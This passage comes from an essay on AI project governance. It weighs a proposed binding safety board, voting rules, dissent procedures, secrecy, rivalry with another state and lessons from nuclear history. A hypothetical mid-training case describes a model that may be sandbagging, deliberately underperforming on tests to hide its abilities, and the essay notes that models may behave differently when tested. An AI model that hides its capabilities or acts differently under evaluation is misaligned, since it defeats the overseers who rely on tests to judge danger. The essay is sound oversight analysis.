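But the same five people would not judge independently at each checkpoint. If they learned nothing new and never changed their minds, four checkpoints would be no stricter than one, and majority voting would still pass 16% of dangerous models. So a supermajority is most valuable when the checkpoints produce little new evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse would require only a simple majority for less risky decisions that the board can reverse, such as approving a new test, and that seems sensible.

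The law would also have to deal with vacancies, which have left the real Safety Board with one member and able to give only informal advice. If an AI project needed four votes from a five-seat board, two vacancies would stop it, so a president who wanted it to continue would have a strong reason to fill them. Vacancies on the Safety Board, by contrast, weaken its oversight. If the law instead required only four fifths of the members then serving, a single remaining member could approve everything alone.

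A board with binding powers might also get information more easily. In 2026 the Safety Board complained that the Department of Energy was withholding unredacted reports and databases. An AI project that withheld documents from its board would risk failing to make its safety case and having to stop work.

### Separate risk estimates and a process for dissent

Hastings-Woodhouse wants one team to estimate the risk and others to manage it. Before each checkpoint, the risk team would estimate the probability of every serious outcome, including loss of control over the model, and the board would set the level of risk it was willing to accept. Brookhaven had no standard for how much risk to accept from its collider.

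Separation would remove one source of bias, but it would not make the estimates accurate. Nobody has a well-tested way to forecast AI catastrophes, and both AI researchers and professional forecasters disagree widely. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the team might use the project's own models, if the board agreed. That could improve ordinary forecasts, but a model that was hiding its abilities would be a poor source on its own danger.

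A second team would audit the project's safety methods and look for ways they could fail while appearing to work. Kent proposed a similar devil's advocate for colliders. Brookhaven's staff kept repeating a flawed test on their leaking reactor pool, so the audit would be most useful if the team could choose its own tests.

She distinguishes dissent procedures that only let employees report a concern from those that require a resolution. Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions, in which a panel of three reviews a dispute and the employee can appeal. The panel should have the right expertise and ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command. She would also let employees remain anonymous by having a representative speak for them, which the Department of Energy's similar process did not allow.

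Such a process might have got Szilard an answer in time. It might also have helped in the dispute at OpenAI, because an independent panel could have examined the safety concerns separately from the question of who had told what to whom. But if only four people have seen a test result, their managers can probably guess which of them made an anonymous complaint.

The design offers little to someone who thinks the project should not exist. Hastings-Woodhouse confines the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaves strategy to elected leaders and their officials. Someone like Rotblat, who left because the reason for the work had disappeared, would have no technical fault to report. Hastings-Woodhouse does ask the project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning a rapid effort, but a halt on principle would depend on their willingness to use it.

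### A worrying result in mid-training

Suppose a government laboratory is six weeks into a twelve-week training run. A technician finds that the unfinished model does badly on questions about cyberattacks when they look like a test, and much better when they look like ordinary work. The test may be faulty, or the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming to hide what it can do. The laboratory needs three weeks to find out which, and according to intelligence reports, a rival state is two months behind.

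In a single-director laboratory, the run continues by default. The technician tells a supervisor, and if the warning reaches the director, the director can stop the run the same afternoon. But the director also launched the run, promised the sponsor a date and would have to explain the lost weeks, so may decide to investigate while training continues. If the result turns out to be sandbagging, the model will by then have trained for three more weeks and will probably be more capable.

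With an advisory board, the run still continues by default while the members read the evidence, ask for more and perhaps recommend a halt. Their advice can strengthen the director's accountability, because it would make it hard to claim ignorance afterwards. But the director can reject the advice, as Truman did in 1950. If the members split, the director can halt or continue and cite some of them in support, much as Maiani could at CERN.

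A binding board could favor either continuing or stopping the run, depending on the default. If four of its five members must vote to stop the run, the run continues by default, and two members who prefer to wait for the investigation can keep it going. Under the rule Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, the technician stops the run first, and it stays stopped by default. If the staff report after three weeks that the test was faulty, the run resumes, and the laboratory has lost about a third of its lead. If they still cannot tell whether it was, two unconvinced members can keep the run stopped.

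The table uses the same invented figures as before, and assumes that the warning has already reached the people deciding.

| Arrangement | Default if people disagree or delay | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a sound run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One director | Run continues | 70% | 20% |
| Advisory board of five | Run continues unless the director acts | Depends on the director | Depends on the director |
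| Binding board, four of five votes needed to stop | Run continues | 53% | 0.7% |
| Binding board, four of five votes needed to continue | Run stays stopped | 97% | 26% |

A binding board can be worse than a single director at stopping dangerous runs if its rules favour continuing. Even the strict board in the last row can act only if it hears about the danger. If the technician's warning had to pass through three supervisors who each forwarded 70% of such warnings, that board would stop only about 33% of dangerous runs, compared with 70% for a single director who heard directly from the technician. A government with limited political capital might do better to secure the technician's right to halt a run before it argues about the board.

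### Secrecy and a rival state

A government AI project would probably be secret, and secrecy helped to hide the criticality hazard at Oak Ridge in the 1940s. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving board members the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors who work there. She also proposes an emergency channel like CRITIC, which the US government has used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

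Fast communication would not have protected the Oak Ridge workers, because they did not know there was anything to report. An AI project could keep its methods secret from outsiders and still tell all its technical staff what a dangerous result would look like. Foreign spies would learn far less from a list of warning signs than from the model itself.

The harder objection to a pause is that a rival state will not wait. If the rival is close behind and careless, a pause could let it build dangerous technology first, with less chance of controlling it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that it is essential to stop authoritarian states from using AI to dominate the world. But she argues that winning the race does not help if nobody can control the resulting system, because an uncontrolled system would be dangerous whoever built it.

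She also proposes an intelligence office to check how close the rival is, separate from the people building AI, who would have a motive to exaggerate the threat. The office is meant to prevent a mistake like the one Bush made about Germany in 1942. It would not have changed much in 1949, when the Soviet Union really had tested an atomic bomb.

If the board confirmed a serious danger and ordered a long pause, her plan would have the United States tell China, provide evidence that China could check, and seek a treaty. Verification is the weak point, because a data centre leaves no physical trace of which calculations it has done, whereas an inspector at a uranium plant can measure how far the uranium has been enriched. Engineers might build controls into the chips, but in 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse cited estimates that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of intensive work and wider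 use would take several years. A pause before then would depend mostly on trust and ordinary intelligence gathering.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that is right, such a delay probably sacrifices little of a country's lead, but it also gains little time for safety research. A halt that also stopped smaller experiments would gain more time and give up more of the lead.

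### Disputed evidence and scarce reviewers

Evidence of danger from AI will usually be open to dispute, as in the sandbagging example. Los Alamos stopped work on the plutonium gun quickly in 1944 partly because nobody could dispute the measurements. An AI laboratory that waited for evidence that clear might not stop until after the harm had occurred. A safety case addresses this problem by putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

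Critics can reply that the rule amounts to a ban, because nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse largely concedes this. She expects pauses to be necessary and says her rules would in effect delay AGI until the science improves. The approval model can lead to the same result when a mistake would be catastrophic.

But a sponsor who has paid for a race is unlikely to accept that answer for long. Congress could create the board one year and weaken it the next. A less demanding standard might last longer. For example, it could let the project continue at its present level of computing power but delay a stronger model until there was a better safety case. This would permit more risk than her design, but less than a strict rule that Congress repeals after the first long halt.

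There may also be too few independent people able to judge the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from the government's AI standards centre and from research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and adding specialists in testing defence technology. Many of the best-qualified people would probably work for the project. Others would know one another, read the same papers and share blind spots. If the five members made the same judgement half the time, the four-vote rule would approve about 17% of dangerous models instead of 3%.

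Choosing by expertise could also tilt the board. In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the concepts tended to perceive the risk differently from those who didn't. A president could influence the board's decisions by picking well-known researchers who had never studied the dangers, or specialists who had already decided that the dangers were overwhelming. Two members who always voted no could block everything under a four-vote rule. Fixed, overlapping terms would at least prevent one president from choosing the whole board at once.

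### Concentrated power

A single national project would give a few people control over a very powerful technology. Hastings-Woodhouse says this problem needs serious attention but is outside the scope of her report, although she does want plans for dealing with an attempted coup by people within the project. She also notes that a handful of companies already hold much of this power.

A board with binding authority could make this worse if it decided how to use the models. She therefore limits it to approving or refusing work on safety grounds, and leaves negotiations with other countries to the government. She admits the line is blurred, since fear of a rival may affect how much risk the members accept. Still, a five-member board that can only refuse work is less dangerous than a single person in command, because the board cannot use the models for its own ends.

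The board would offer less protection from the president. A president who could dismiss its members at will, or fill it with loyalists, could soon get a supermajority for anything. A laboratory shared by several countries, such as EFAI, has some protection because no single government appoints everyone. But sharing control slows decisions, and governments with a common rival might all want the same risky model.

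### Whether nuclear history is a useful guide

Most of the well-documented cases of halts and dissent come from nuclear laboratories, but AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that matter to a decision to halt. Well-understood physics ruled out igniting the atmosphere, but no comparable theory sets a limit on what a new AI model can do. There is also evidence that some models can tell a test from ordinary use, so unlike plutonium, they may behave differently when tested. And if thieves copy a model, a halt at the original laboratory does not stop them from using the copies.

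These are good reasons not to borrow nuclear safety figures or assume that nuclear inspections would work on computers. They matter less to whether a technician dares to interrupt an expert, or whether a manager funds a cheap precaution. Brookhaven's missing wells had little to do with nuclear physics. Some of the other cases were not nuclear, including Bell's withdrawal from speech recognition and the ending of Total Information Awareness.

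Some nuclear comparisons are misleading. The Manhattan Project's scientists had good reason to rule out igniting the atmosphere, but Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the project accepted a small risk of it and presents this as a sign of its tolerance for danger. The scientists took a much clearer risk with the fallout. An AI project that prepared only for the end of the world could likewise neglect less dramatic harms.

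The differences also make some parts of the problem easier. Parts of the Los Alamos plutonium facility took more than three years to restart, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that pausing a training run is technically simple. Staff can save a copy of the model, continue later from the same point, and use the computers in the meantime to investigate the warning. The laboratory would lose time and some of its lead, but seldom the work itself.
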